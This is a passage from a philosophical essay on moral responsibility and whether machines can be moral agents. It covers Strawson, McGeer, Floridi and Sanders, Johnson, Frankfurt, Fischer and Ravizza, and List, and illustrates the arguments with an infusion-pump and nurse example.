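Strawson (1962), in *Freedom and Resentment*, answers theories of this kind, though his footnotes cite P. H. Nowell-Smith rather than Smart. He calls their defenders "optimists". They think blame would still be justified if everything we do were determined, because it would still regulate behaviour usefully. "Pessimists" reply that blame is justified only if people deserve it, and that nobody could deserve it if determinism were true. Strawson agrees with the pessimists that the optimists have left out something vital, but he thinks the missing thing is an ordinary fact about human relationships.

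He begins with resentment. If someone treads on my hand while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but I will resent only the contempt. We care a great deal about what other people's actions show about their attitude to us, and we demand some goodwill from them. Resentment is our reaction when they ignore that demand, and gratitude, its opposite, is our reaction when they show us goodwill.

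The contrast between excuses and exemptions rests on this demand. An excuse such as "He didn't know" removes my resentment, but I can go on expecting goodwill from him. We exempt someone deeply deranged by dropping the demand itself and taking the objective attitude. This attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude or forgiveness. Strawson says that we can fight or negotiate with such a person, but not quarrel or reason with him.

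The vocabulary of feedback belongs to what *Freedom and Resentment* calls the objective attitude. It describes what happens when someone departs from a standard and how others bring him back, and it could apply to a person nobody considers responsible. The paper concludes that a theory built only on policy, treatment and control omits part of what we mean by moral responsibility. This objection concerns what blame is, so it would stand even if blame regulated conduct perfectly.

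Strawson's account of forgiveness helps clarify what blame demands. On his account, someone who asks for forgiveness partly admits that others could properly resent the attitude she showed, and partly disowns that attitude for the future. Someone who forgives her accepts this and gives up the resentment. So a patient who blames a nurse wants her to answer for her attitude, whereas a technician who adjusts a pump is only looking for a new reading.

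Strawson extends this from victims to bystanders and wrongdoers. Indignation is resentment on another person's behalf, and guilt and remorse are the attitudes of someone who accepts that the demand applies to herself. He thinks the three kinds of attitude belong together, and that we would regard a person without any guilt or remorse as lacking moral sense and so as exempt from blame. This gives conscience a different role from the one it has in the 2001 model, where it is an inner loop that takes over enforcement when the social loop fails. For Strawson, blaming someone makes sense only if she is capable of guilt.

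He also explains why punishment can be compatible with respect. When we are indignant with someone, we withdraw some of our goodwill because we still count her as a member of the moral community who has broken its demands. She may accept the penalty as deserved, whereas a person who accepts treatment accepts it only as something that will do him good.

Strawson also worries about the optimists' advice to treat blame as a tool. He thinks that if we took this attitude toward all offenders, we would end up taking it toward everyone, and that only the authorities could act on such advice. This worry has less force against the 2001 model, in which ordinary people correct one another, though they would still do so the way technicians correct pumps.

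Strawson thinks it is practically inconceivable that human beings would give up resentment altogether, even if something else regulated conduct better. We can take the objective view of normal people for a while, as a relief from the strain of dealing with them or as an aid to policy, but we can't keep it up. If we could choose, he says, we would have to weigh what human life would gain and lose. Some readers object that this shows we are attached to blame without showing that blame is fair.

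A second difficulty is that Strawson never defined reactive attitudes exactly. Jonathan Bennett tried to analyse the concept more precisely and to explain why such attitudes conflict with the objective attitude, but by his own account he failed. He hoped that Strawson would take up the problem, but Strawson declined. Anyone building a system with reactive attitudes would therefore have little to work from.

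### Blame that builds what it appeals to

Strawson's closing concession, which many readers overlook, is that the optimist's view is right if radically modified. He accepted that praise and blame regulate conduct, and that we might have good reason to change a practice of blaming that turned out not to. In his view, the mistake is to think of these practices as mere devices, because they "do not merely exploit our natures, they express them."

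*P. F. Strawson's Consequentialism* (McGeer, 2014) builds on this passage. Resentment is about something in the past, but it also tends to last until the other person responds suitably. If the nurse explains herself, or apologises and promises to take more care, the patient might forgive her. Even his anger is encouraging, because nobody demands goodwill from a person they have given up on. People become better at seeing what others can expect of them through many such exchanges, a process McGeer calls "scaffolding".

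Blame therefore helps to develop the capacity that makes someone a proper target of blame. McGeer calls this capacity "co-reactivity", roughly the ability to respond to other people's reactive attitudes as demands one may have to meet. A pump that sounds an alarm when hit lacks it, but a nurse who snaps back that an accusation is unfair has it, because she understands that she faces a moral judgement and is disputing it.

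The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups McGeer with Vargas, who proposed the "agency cultivation model" (2013) and also judges blaming practices by the moral agency they foster. Both give blame a more specific purpose than Smart did. Frightening a nurse into checking screens might change her behaviour, but it would do little to make her more responsive to what she owes her patients.

People have the capacity to different degrees. This resolves an apparent circle, in which blame isn't needed to build the capacity if the nurse already has it and looks unfair if she lacks it. *Freedom and Resentment* describes how parents treat a child partly as someone to train and partly as someone who can answer for herself, and how the balance gradually shifts. A new nurse may be able to understand a complaint about her carelessness but not yet notice the carelessness unprompted.

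The answer works less well for people who may never have had much of the capacity. McGeer discusses Robert Harris, a murderer with a horrific childhood, and says that he is exactly the sort of person we should hold responsible, because doing so could develop a capacity that may be only "nascent" in him. California executed Harris in 1992. McGeer's reasoning could support arguing with him and demanding remorse, but it doesn't support executing him, because that left him no time to become a better moral agent.

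McGeer also has to explain how blame can serve a purpose without being merely a tool. She compares it with friendship. Friendships make the world better, but a person who helps a friend only after calculating the benefit to the world isn't acting as a friend. A friend can usually help without a second thought, provided that she notices when something is wrong, such as when she is asked to help move a body. Similarly, we can blame people sincerely and stop when we notice warning signs, such as evident delusion. McGeer adds that the purpose of blame is regulation through this kind of engagement between people, not regulation by any available means.

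### Recalibrating, disciplining and blaming

Suppose a pump set to deliver 10 millilitres an hour drifts to 12. A technician measures the flow, compares it with the setting and adjusts the pump. Once the flow is back at 10, nothing more needs to be done. It would be odd to stay angry with the pump or to wonder whether it deserved the adjustment.

Now suppose a nurse saw the figure 100, knew it was probably wrong, and pressed "confirm" because she was late for her break. The hospital can warn her, retrain her or suspend her. Discipline requires more of the nurse than recalibration requires of a pump, since she has to understand the rule and want to avoid the penalty. But a manager can approach discipline much as the technician approaches recalibration. The manager needn't care whether she thinks the warning is fair, as long as she checks the screen from now on.

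When the patient blames her, he accuses her of caring more about her break than about his safety. That accusation can be false, for example if a doctor had told her that this patient needed the higher rate. In that case he should stop blaming her, even if more blame would make her more careful. The manager might still have good reason to retrain her, because retraining doesn't imply that she did anything wrong.

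The difference is clearer if the nurse was working her last shift before retirement. There is no point in recalibrating a pump that is about to be scrapped or retraining a nurse who is about to retire, but her retirement doesn't weaken the patient's complaint. Smart could reply that blaming her will influence other nurses, but the patient isn't thinking of them and would have the same complaint if none of them ever heard about it. Vargas and McGeer have a better reply because they can justify the practice of blame as a whole. A community that dropped its complaints whenever a wrongdoer retired would hardly be demanding goodwill from anyone.

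The hospital might instead give her a wristband that buzzes whenever she is about to confirm a rate without reading it. She then checks every dose for the rest of her career but never thinks about the patient again. The standard, the comparison and the correction are all in place, and the error has gone, but the patient still hasn't had an answer. McGeer can explain what is missing because her account makes engagement between the two people part of the goal. However, McGeer has to add that engagement herself, because the idea of feedback doesn't require it.

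The feedback model is better at explaining how blame can backfire. Nurses who expect blame may hide their mistakes, and the hospital then loses the information it needs to prevent further ones. This is a good reason to investigate some errors without asking who is at fault. Strawson's account allows for such investigations as a use of the objective attitude in making policy, but the feedback model predicts the problem, because blame is a correction that depends on mistakes being reported and here it discourages reporting.

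A more ambitious model might treat blame as two loops, in which each person can correct the other. Suppose the nurse answers that she had fourteen pumps to watch and had not sat down for nine hours, and the patient becomes angry at the hospital instead. The model could show that his complaint changed her attitude and her reply changed his, but flattery or a threat might also have changed his attitude. To show that he accepted an excuse, the model would need some way to distinguish a good reason from pressure that has the same effect.

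## Can a system be a moral agent without being responsible?

On Strawson's account, we would exempt from blame a person who could feel no guilt or remorse. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders deny that such an exemption rules out moral agency. They argue that a program can be a moral agent, and a good or evil one, without having a mind or being responsible for anything.

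The nurse who keyed in 10 is a moral agent with an excuse for one overdose, but the agents Floridi and Sanders describe could never be responsible for anything they did.

The idea that a system can be a moral agent without being responsible grew out of a problem about harmful software. Philosophers have traditionally divided evils into moral ones, such as torture, which people commit, and natural ones, such as earthquakes. In *Artificial Evil*, Floridi and Sanders argue that the harms caused by autonomous software are a hybrid of the two. People wrote the software, so the harm is hardly natural, but perhaps none of them did anything wrong.

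### Agents and levels of abstraction

People have never agreed on what counts as an agent. In *The Ethics of Information*, Floridi (2013) thinks this is because they try to define agency without first saying which features of a thing they are looking at. He calls each feature an observable, and a chosen set of observables a level of abstraction. A nurse might describe an infusion pump by the rate on its screen and the sound of its alarm, an accountant by its price and age, and an engineer by its code. All three are describing the same pump at different levels, so they need not disagree. Floridi sees the same method in Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. Rather than define intelligence, Turing chose a level, a typed conversation, and asked what a machine would have to do at that level.

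At any level, a thing's state is the set of values its observables have at a given moment, and its transition rules determine which state comes next. Floridi and Sanders use these ideas to define three criteria for agency:

- A thing is interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing state. Floridi adds that it must be able to act on its surroundings too.
- It is autonomous if it can also change state without a stimulus.
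- It is adaptable if its interactions can change its transition rules.

"Autonomous" is a much weaker word here than in moral philosophy, and Behdadi and Munthe replace it with "independent" to avoid confusion.

Floridi illustrates the criteria by imagining that we watch various things through an ordinary video camera for 30 seconds, ignoring whatever the camera can't show and whatever we already know. *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory* (Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri, 2026) reports how three simple objects and one program fare under the criteria.

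| Thing observed | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | No | No | No |
| Pendulum | No | Yes | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Yes |
| Program that screens job applications | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A pendulum keeps moving with nobody touching it, but it doesn't respond to anything we can see. A thermostat responds to the temperature and otherwise stays as it is. Of the three systems considered here, only the third, a program that ranks applications, is an agent, because it responds to each application it reads, keeps sorting when no new ones arrive, and changes its ranking rules as it gets results.

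The thermostat's "yes" for adaptability is surprising. Presumably it counts as adaptable because someone can change the temperature at which it switches on. By that standard, an alarm clock is an agent, since it responds to its buttons, moves its hands unprompted, and rings according to a rule its owner can change. Floridi also describes adaptability more strictly, as learning a way of operating from experience. The theory needs this stricter definition, which would exclude both the clock and the thermostat.

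An agent is a moral agent if it can do good or evil. Floridi and Sanders model the difference between good and evil as a threshold on the observables, such as a maximum rate for giving a drug. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold, and morally evil otherwise.

### A pump that learns

Suppose a manufacturer adds a learning feature to a pump that delivers a painkiller at 10 millilitres an hour. The drug can slow breathing, so when a patient takes fewer than ten breaths a minute, the pump cuts the delivery rate by a stored percentage, initially 20. If the patient hasn't recovered within five minutes, the pump raises the stored percentage by 10 percentage points for next time. It also switches to a night setting at midnight.

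A nurse on the ward can observe the patient's breathing, the pump's rate and the time. When the breathing slows on Monday, the pump cuts the rate to 8, which isn't enough. The same slow breathing makes it cut the rate to 7 on Wednesday, which still isn't enough, and to 6 on Friday, when the patient recovers. At the nurse's level, the pump is interactive because it responds to breathing, autonomous because it changes its setting at midnight by itself, and adaptable because experience has changed how it responds. It is therefore an agent, and because it can injure people, it is a moral agent.

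The engineer who designed the pump can also observe the stored percentage and the instructions for updating it. At that level, the pump followed the same program all week and only a number in its memory changed, so it doesn't look adaptable and is not an agent. Floridi remarks that adaptability may follow from the other two criteria when a system's rules are a visible part of its state. We could therefore call the percentage a rule and say that the pump is adaptable at both levels. But we can't tell from the definition whether the percentage is a rule or just another value.

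Suppose the doctors set a threshold of 7 millilitres an hour for any patient whose breathing is that slow. The pump violated it on Monday and respected it on Wednesday and Friday. By the 2004 definition, one violation makes the pump evil, even though it has since improved. Most student nurses would also be evil in this sense, as would almost anything else that learns by trial and error.

The criteria for agency don't determine where to put the threshold. In his 2013 book, Floridi offers the general standard that evil actions destroy or impoverish things that exist, all of which have at least minimal worth. This explains why harming a patient is bad, but the doctors would still have to choose the threshold's value.

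### Accountable but not responsible

Floridi and Sanders agree that we do not blame programs, because programs have no psychology. But they say we can still "rightly consider them sources of evils" (quoted in Behdadi and Munthe). Floridi calls such a program accountable, but not responsible, for what it does.

Floridi illustrates the distinction with parents whose son, now in his thirties, turns out to be a serial killer. The parents may be responsible for how he turned out, and people may blame them bitterly, but they are not accountable and won't go to prison. In the same way, Floridi says, engineers are responsible for how they design an artificial agent but may not be accountable for what it does.

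We let the parents off because their son is responsible for what he did. He is an adult who understood what he was doing and could have refrained. A program has no such responsibility, so we need some other reason to let its engineers off.

Separating moral agency from responsibility has a practical use. When a program causes harm, we can censure it by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it, whether or not it has a mind. Floridi and Sanders count this as an advantage, because we have no direct access to anyone else's mental states. They also think we can sometimes stop looking for a guilty person. Large teams often build software from components of uncertain origin, and other people then maintain it for years. Other programs may write parts of it, and it can interact with further software in ways nobody foresaw.

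That is a fair description of how the missing alert might have come about, and a hospital would be right to withdraw the pump before finding out. But it is risky to stop looking for a guilty person too early. Wiener warned about managers who place responsibility on a device to avoid it themselves, and calling the pump the source of the evil could help the manager who left the recall letter unopened do the same. Floridi insists that calling a program a moral agent doesn't relieve its creator of responsibility, so somebody still has to investigate the people involved.

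### Does the choice of level decide the answer?

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, object that an artificial agent can look very different to its user and its designer. They picture the agent as controlled by a table, in effect a list of what to do in each situation. If the agent cannot modify the table, its designer can see that it is unlike a human being, even if a user can't. Von Foerster's box with two buttons is a simple example, because it seems to change its rules to someone pressing the buttons, but anyone who can see its internal state knows that it never does. Grodzinsky and colleagues conclude that an agent with a fixed table is not a moral agent and that its designer bears full responsibility for it.

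They also consider an agent that can rewrite its whole table and meets all of Floridi and Sanders's conditions. They argue that the designer still has strong responsibility for such an agent, because the original constraints strongly influence the direction of its changes. Floridi could accept this, since he never says designers are innocent. The disagreement is about agents with fixed tables, which are moral agents at one level and not at another.

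Floridi replies that some levels are better than others, for example because they are more informative or explain more. The most detailed level is not always the best. He says that if we stopped calling something a moral agent as soon as we could trace its behaviour to its design, we might one day have to conclude from neuroscience that there are no moral agents.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the designer's view must be the true one, but it doesn't settle which level to use for the pump. The best choice seems to depend on what we want to know. The nurse's level is good enough for deciding whether to keep using the pump tonight. To find out who should answer for Monday's dose, we need the engineer's level, because it shows that someone chose 20 as the starting percentage. Whether the pump is a moral agent then has no single answer. We would never accept that about the nurse,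 who is still a moral agent when described in a neurologist's terms.

### Moral entities

Deborah Johnson thinks that levels separating a machine's behaviour from the people who design and use it are irrelevant to moral agency. In *Computer systems*, Johnson (2006) requires an action to involve a bodily movement caused by the agent's own beliefs and desires, an intention to act, and an effect on someone the movement can help or harm. She grants that computers plausibly meet every condition except the one about mental states.

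The intention to act matters most to Johnson because she locates freedom there. In her example, John and Jack have the same beliefs about Mary and the same desire to stop her from doing something terrible, and each has a gun within reach, but only John shoots. Johnson says that John freely formed an intention that Jack did not.

Johnson argues that computers get intentionality from their designers, who set them up to respond to certain inputs in certain ways. She compares them to a landmine that kills a child years after a war. Neither the designer nor the soldiers meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. It would be a mistake to treat the mine as morally neutral, like a falling rock. Johnson calls such things moral entities, which belong in moral evaluation together with their designers and users but aren't moral agents by themselves.

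Johnson applies the same analysis to a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them, and learns to do it better. Its designer and user may no longer know exactly how it works. She argues that it still learns as its designer programmed it to, and that people who release something they don't understand are taking a risk they should answer for. Her argument is very close to Wiener's view, and it shows that unpredictability alone doesn't transfer responsibility from the designer to the machine.

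Johnson's argument is weaker as a proof that no computer could ever be a moral agent. Floridi and Sanders point out that genes and education programme people too. Behdadi and Munthe add that if being designed ruled out agency, it would be hard to explain why a strict upbringing doesn't. Johnson could appeal to freedom instead, but she calls human freedom "somewhat mysterious" and says we have no way of knowing whether a computer's unpredictability resembles it. If so, we should be unsure whether a computer could be free, but she concludes that computers "can never be" moral agents.

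She also makes a practical argument that if we treat machines as independent agents, we may come to think that technology develops by itself and stop examining the choices of those who build it. This is a good reason to be careful with the word "agent", whatever the truth about freedom.

### Moral in name only?

In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma starts from the observation that agents perform acts. A tree grows leaves, but growing them isn't an act in this sense. Himma also holds that a moral agent is, by definition, answerable for its conduct. On this view, a moral agent that could never be responsible is a contradiction.

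Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri make a similar objection to mindless morality. We explain why someone drinks a glass of milk by what the person believes and wants, such as the belief that milk will quench their thirst. A hiring program can treat applicants unjustly, but it has no concept of justice, and we can explain everything it does by causes alone. They call what the program does behaviour rather than action. In their view, Floridi extends moral agency to more things by removing most of its content.

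Floridi answers that artificial agents can behave in goal-directed ways, and that intentions and free will are nice to have but unnecessary. He thinks they make poor criteria because we can't reliably detect either. Behdadi and Munthe note that this difficulty supports a more modest conclusion just as well. We could keep the traditional concept, which requires mental states, and treat anything that behaves like a moral agent *as if* it had them.

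That option wouldn't help the learning pump, which behaves like a moral agent only in Floridi and Sanders's thin sense of the term. A rescue dog that finds a buried child is a better case for them. Everyone is delighted with the dog, and nobody thinks it understood its duty. Floridi and Sanders want to say the dog did something morally good. Many people would agree, although they might mean only that they are glad the dog did it.

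### Which practices should include machines?

Behdadi and Munthe think this debate has become unproductive, partly because its participants use different concepts of moral agency. They suggest asking how far machines should take part in human practices that normally assume agency and responsibility, instead of asking what makes something a moral agent.

A hospital has many such practices, and some may suit the learning pump while others do not. The pump could contribute to an incident review, because its log records what it did and when. The ward could also give it more independence in stages, as it would a new nurse, and withdraw some if it performs badly. Asking the pump for an apology would be pointless. The hospital can settle all this without deciding whether the pump is a moral agent.

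The proposal faces what Behdadi and Munthe call a demarcation problem. A rule strict enough to keep every machine out of a practice may also exclude some people who belong in it, and loosening the rule to include them all may admit machines that don't belong. For example, if only those who can explain their decisions may take part in the incident review, the rule might exclude a nurse in shock and admit a program that produces fluent explanations.

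It is also hard to decide who should take part in a practice without asking what participants must be able to do. An apology, for example, is worth having because the person who gives it can mean it. Behdadi and Munthe allow for this, since they expect the old arguments about consciousness and rationality to return as arguments about whom to include. Their approach makes those arguments more manageable, because an apology may require quite different abilities from an incident review.

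### A new meaning for an old term

If the value of calling a program a moral agent is that we may then modify, disconnect or delete it, the label adds little. Engineers can do all of that to an ordinary pump, and the real recall of 2026 went ahead without anybody asking whether the pumps were adaptable.

Adaptability affects how we should correct a machine. If the learning pump has settled on a dangerous percentage, resetting it to 20 may not help for long, because the same experience could lead the pump to choose the dangerous percentage again. Someone would have to change what it learns from. The three criteria therefore identify an important class of systems, those that can develop their own ways of causing harm. The theory is useful as a functional account of accountability in Floridi's sense.

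Floridi and Sanders's account mostly redefines moral agency. They acknowledge that the main drawback of their approach is that it enlarges the class of moral agents. A more serious drawback is that it ignores distinctions among the moral agents we already have. Like the 1943 method, it groups the nurse who sets a pump to 100 by mistake with the one who does it to kill, because both have crossed the same threshold. Floridi and Sanders could choose a level with more observables, such as whether each nurse would have stopped if a colleague had pointed at the screen. But that observable measures how a person responds to reasons, and they had hoped to explain moral agency without appealing to mental states.

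## Can the capacities behind responsibility be defined by what they do?

Some of the most influential theories of responsibility rest on facts about how a person would behave in different circumstances, such as whether a nurse would have stopped if a colleague had pointed at the screen. These theories are compatibilist, which means that on their view people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true, that is, even if the past and the laws of nature together settle everything anyone does.

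If responsibility required uncaused choices, no deterministic program could be responsible, and perhaps no person could either. Compatibilists reject that requirement, which removes an easy reason for exempting machines. They ask what sort of process produced an act, and what that process would have produced in other circumstances. A system made of other materials could in principle run the same process, so these theories lend themselves to a functional account. But compatibilists need not accept one, since they can also require feelings, as Strawson did when he exempted people incapable of guilt.

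The oldest compatibilist test shows how easily a functional definition can go wrong. On this test, someone could have done otherwise if she would have done otherwise had she wanted to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) describes Danielle, a girl who is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father offers her a black puppy or a blond one, and she happily picks up the black one. She passes the test because she would have picked up the blond puppy had she wanted to, yet she was not able to choose it. A pump also passes if we treat its setting as what it wants, because it would have delivered 10 millilitres an hour had it been set to 10.

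### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that responsibility does not require the ability to do otherwise. In his example, Jones decides to shoot Smith. Black also wants Smith dead, and has secretly arranged to take control of Jones if Jones shows any sign of wavering. Jones never wavers and shoots Smith for his own reasons. Jones couldn't have avoided shooting Smith, but he seems fully to blame because Black never intervened. Philosophers still dispute the example. If it works, we should judge responsibility by how the act actually came about.

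In 1971, Frankfurt gave a functional account of the capacities behind responsibility by distinguishing two levels of desire. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug, and a second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. For example, a therapist might want to feel a craving for narcotics, to understand a patient better, without wanting to take any. A second-order volition is the wish for a particular desire to actually move one to act.

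An unwilling addict wants to take the drug but also wants not to, and she wants the second desire to win. When the craving wins, she takes the drug, but not of her own free will. A willing addict is glad that the craving moves her, and Frankfurt holds her responsible for taking the drug. But the philosopher Scanlon points out that she still lacks free will in Frankfurt's sense, because the desire she acts on is only by coincidence the one she wants to act on. Frankfurt describes a match of this kind as "only a happy chance" in a passage quoted on a Pomona College course page.

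A functionalist can define a second-order volition by its function, which is to settle which of several competing desires should lead to action. Engineers could build a drug pump with one part that speeds up delivery, another that keeps the dose under its limit, and a third that determines which of the two takes priority. The third part would have that function, but nobody would conclude that the pump wants to be careful. The functionalist can reply that the first two parts do too little to count as desires, since a desire combines with many beliefs to produce many different acts. That seems right, but it means that desire is harder to explain than the second level that ranks desires.

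Gary Watson objected that people can feel at odds with their second-order desires as well as their first-order ones, and that a third level would only move the conflict up. Ashby's homeostat had the same difficulty, because any loop that revised its limits would have needed its own standard. Frankfurt later answered that the regress can stop when a higher-order desire has no rival and the person judges that further thought would not change her mind. But an addict who has given up the struggle might satisfy that condition, so Frankfurt added that the person must take an active part in settling her own will. It is hard to say what taking an active part means without assuming the kind of agent he set out to explain.

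### Responding to reasons

Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control has the advantage that we can test much of it by asking what would happen in particular cases. Jones's case at first poses a problem for them, because with Black ready to intervene, no reason would have stopped him. They therefore examine the mechanism that produced the act, here Jones's ordinary deliberation, instead of Jones in his whole situation. We imagine the case without Black and ask how the same deliberation would have responded to other reasons.

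The mechanism must be receptive to reasons, meaning that it recognises them, and reactive to them, meaning that it can turn them into action. A supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* illustrates the difference with Matilda, who is enjoying a dance so much that she would not stop waltzing for $100, though she would for $1,000. If she would also stop for any larger sum, her responses form a coherent pattern. If she would stop for $1,000 but not for $1,001, they don't, and she is not receptive in the right way. If she hears that her mother has been badly hurt, admits that she ought to go, and carries on dancing, she is receptive to that reason but does not react to it.

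Fischer and Ravizza require a good deal of receptivity to reasons, including some moral ones, but very little reactivity. It is enough that the mechanism would react to one sufficient reason to do otherwise. A stricter condition would excuse everyone who knowingly does wrong, because such people by definition fail to react to a reason they recognise.

We can apply the same tests to a machine. The table compares a competent nurse with a pump that rejects any rate above a fixed limit.

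| Situation | Pump | Nurse |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is above the limit | Stops | Stops |
| The rate is under the limit, but the patient is a small child | Runs | Stops |
| The patient will die without a rate above the limit | Stops | Gets a doctor to approve the rate |
| The patient has refused the drug | Runs | Stops |

The pump responds to a number that usually goes with a reason, while the nurse responds to the patient's safety and wishes. Engineers could add a weight sensor, an emergency override and a record of consent, and the pump would then match the nurse on all four rows. But it would fail again on the first case they hadn't anticipated. A functionalist would probably say that a system recognises reasons once it can handle new cases sensibly, and that we judge the nurse by the same test. I don't see a better test, though it leaves the boundary vague.

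Deciding which mechanism to test is a harder problem. Fischer and Ravizza imagine Brown, who is addicted to a drug called Plezu and would turn it down only if an exceptionally strong reason gave him more energy or focus. They say a different mechanism would then be at work, so his refusal wouldn't show that his usual one is reactive. Michael McKenna objects that it might be the same mechanism, which reacts only to strong reasons. The same problem arises for a nurse who might read every screen carefully if her own son were the patient. Unless we know whether she would be using the same mechanism, we can't use that case to show that she was able to read the screen for a stranger. The theory has no rule for deciding whether two cases involve the same mechanism, and a functional account needs one because it must identify the mechanism that has the function.

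Fischer and Ravizza also require that the mechanism be the agent's own. An agent makes it her own by taking responsibility for it, normally while growing up. This involves seeing that her choices affect the world and accepting that others may fairly resent or thank her for them. She must also form these beliefs in a suitable way, so a hypnotist could not give them to her. No infusion pump has gone through anything like this process. But the condition also seems to excuse a hospital manager who has never seen himself as the source of any harm, even though we often blame people for failing to see the harm they cause.

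### Who counts as a chooser?

The philosopher Christian List approaches free will through the way we explain behaviour. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, gives three conditions that he takes to be necessary and together sufficient:

- Intentional agency: the system can pursue goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it has more than one course of action open to it.
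- Causal control: those beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

List adapts Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" to find out whether something meets these conditions. We take this stance when we predict what something will do by working out what would make sense for it to do, given what it believes and wants. For Dennett, anything we can usefully predict this way across a wide range of cases is by definition an intentional system. List thinks this makes agency depend too much on the observer. He treats the stance's success as evidence of a real capacity, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive.

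Causal control can be tested. Suppose a committee member raises her arm because she intends to vote yes. Her intention controls the act if she would not have raised her arm without that intention, and if she would still have raised it with the same intention in similar circumstances. The exact pattern of her neurons' firing fails the first condition, because a slightly different pattern would usually also have raised her arm. The intention therefore explains more than the pattern does.

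The second condition seems to conflict with determinism. List answers that what is possible depends on the level of description. Suppose, as a great simplification, that a nurse's brain can be in one of four detailed states. State 1 always leads to state 3, in which she stops the pump, and state 2 always leads to state 4, in which she presses "confirm". The process is deterministic because each detailed state has exactly one successor. In ordinary terms, though, she is "hesitating" in both state 1 and state 2. At that level of description, a nurse who is hesitating may do either, and List thinks people choose at this level.

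The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this looks like luck. Nothing in the nurse's psychology determines whether she is in state 1 or state 2, and she has no power over the laws that link her brain states to her choices. We could also find open possibilities in a roulette wheel by describing it vaguely enough. List can exclude the wheel because nobody needs to think of it as choosing a number, but then the first condition excludes it and the second adds little. List comes close to accepting this, since he argues that explaining an agent's actions by its beliefs and goals already assumes that it had options.

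The pump fails List's test because the feedback loop explains its behaviour more simply than saying that it wants a flow of 100 and believes that the flow is 98. List excludes thermostats and chess computers on the same grounds. A competent adult passes, since we can't explain why a nurse stays late for a frightened patient without mentioning what she believes and cares about. A nurse who knocked over a drip stand while sleepwalking would fail the test, and a court would excuse her.

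List adds that the same reasoning would apply to an AI system so complex that explaining it without referring to beliefs and goals was practically infeasible. Complexity alone would not be enough, so free will would not depend only on how clever we are. The intentional stance also has to work, meaning that attributing beliefs and goals to the system must help explain what it does. Storms are extremely hard to explain in physical terms, but attributing beliefs and goals to them doesn't help.

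List holds that free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, so even a system that passed his test for free will would not yet be open to blame. He thinks it plausible that great apes have free will in his sense, but they largely lack the capacity for moral thought. He does not say whether any existing AI system has free will, though Frank Martela argues that some agents built on language models do. List also does not analyse moral thought. Fischer and Ravizza's receptivity to moral reasons could supply part of that analysis, since it too concerns what an agent would recognise in various cases.

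### Organised groups

List thinks that companies can meet his three conditions as well. Economists explain a firm's conduct by its aims and options, much as they explain a person's. List cites Kendy Hess, who argues that corporations act from their own mechanisms that respond to reasons, even though they may look like puppets.

List and Philip Pettit had argued earlier, in *Group Agency* (2011), that a group is fit to be held responsible for a choice if it meets three conditions, none of which refers to a brain or a body. The group must face a morally significant choice, in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong. It must have the understanding and evidence it needs to judge the options. And it must have enough control to choose between them.

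List and Pettit use voting puzzles to answer the objection that a group's judgement is just a summary of what its members think. In a made-up example of such a puzzle, a hospital committee has to decide whether to keep using a batch of faulty pumps. Its members agree that it should do so only if the fault is rare and nurses can catch it.

| Member | Is the fault rare? | Can nurses catch it? | Keep the pumps? |
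|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer | Yes | No | No |
| Doctor | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the majority view is not, because majorities accept both reasons for keeping the pumps but reject the conclusion. A committee that has to defend its decisions can avoid this by voting only on the reasons and accepting whatever follows. It then keeps the pumps, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. The way the committee reasons explains why the hospital kept them, rather than what most of its members believed about the pumps.

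Critics reply that only a group's members can be responsible. Manuel Velasquez argued in 1983 that a person is responsible for an act only if the intention and the bodily movement belong to the same agent. A corporation has no body, so every vote and signature is made by an individual. List and Pettit accept that individuals carry out everything a group does, but think the group can also control the result. They compare this to water boiling in a sealed flask until the flask breaks. One particular molecule may trigger the break, but the boiling made it more or less certain that some molecule would. In the same way, a company can arrange its procedures so that if one employee doesn't send an order, another will.

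List and Pettit also argue that if we blame only individuals, we may find nobody to blame. All three members of the committee voted honestly, and perhaps reasonably. People could even set up organisations to cause harm that nobody has to answer for. This is a good reason to hold organisations liable, but it doesn't prove that they deserve blame, because some harms may be nobody's fault. The committee's ability to hear a complaint, discuss whether it is fair, and change how it decides supports List and Pettit's view better, since no single member can do all this alone. On the functional tests, this puts the committee much closer to the nurse than to the pump. But the committee understands the complaint only because its members do. Groups therefore show that a responsible agent need not be a single organism, but not whether all of its parts could be mindless.

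### When someone else installs the reasons

Suppose engineers build a machine with all these capacities. It weighs moral reasons, handles cases nobody foresaw, and endorses its own motives. It might still seem wrong to blame the machine, because the engineers gave it those motives.

Alfred Mele has a well-known example of how this can happen to a person. Ann is a philosopher who loves working hard. Her colleague Beth works less and has a varied, happy life. Their dean has scientists secretly alter Beth overnight, so that she wakes with Ann's values. Beth is surprised by them but endorses them fully. From then on the two women would respond to any situation in much the same way, yet many people think Ann is responsible for how she lives and Beth is not.

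If those people are right, responsibility depends partly on an agent's history, not only on what the agent can do now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares responsibility on this view to sunburn. Two burns may look and feel exactly alike, but only the one caused by the sun is a sunburn. A functional account of the capacities could then be correct and still leave out the history that responsibility requires. Fischer and Ravizza try to add that history with their ownership condition, which rules Beth out because she did not acquire her new values through any process of her own.

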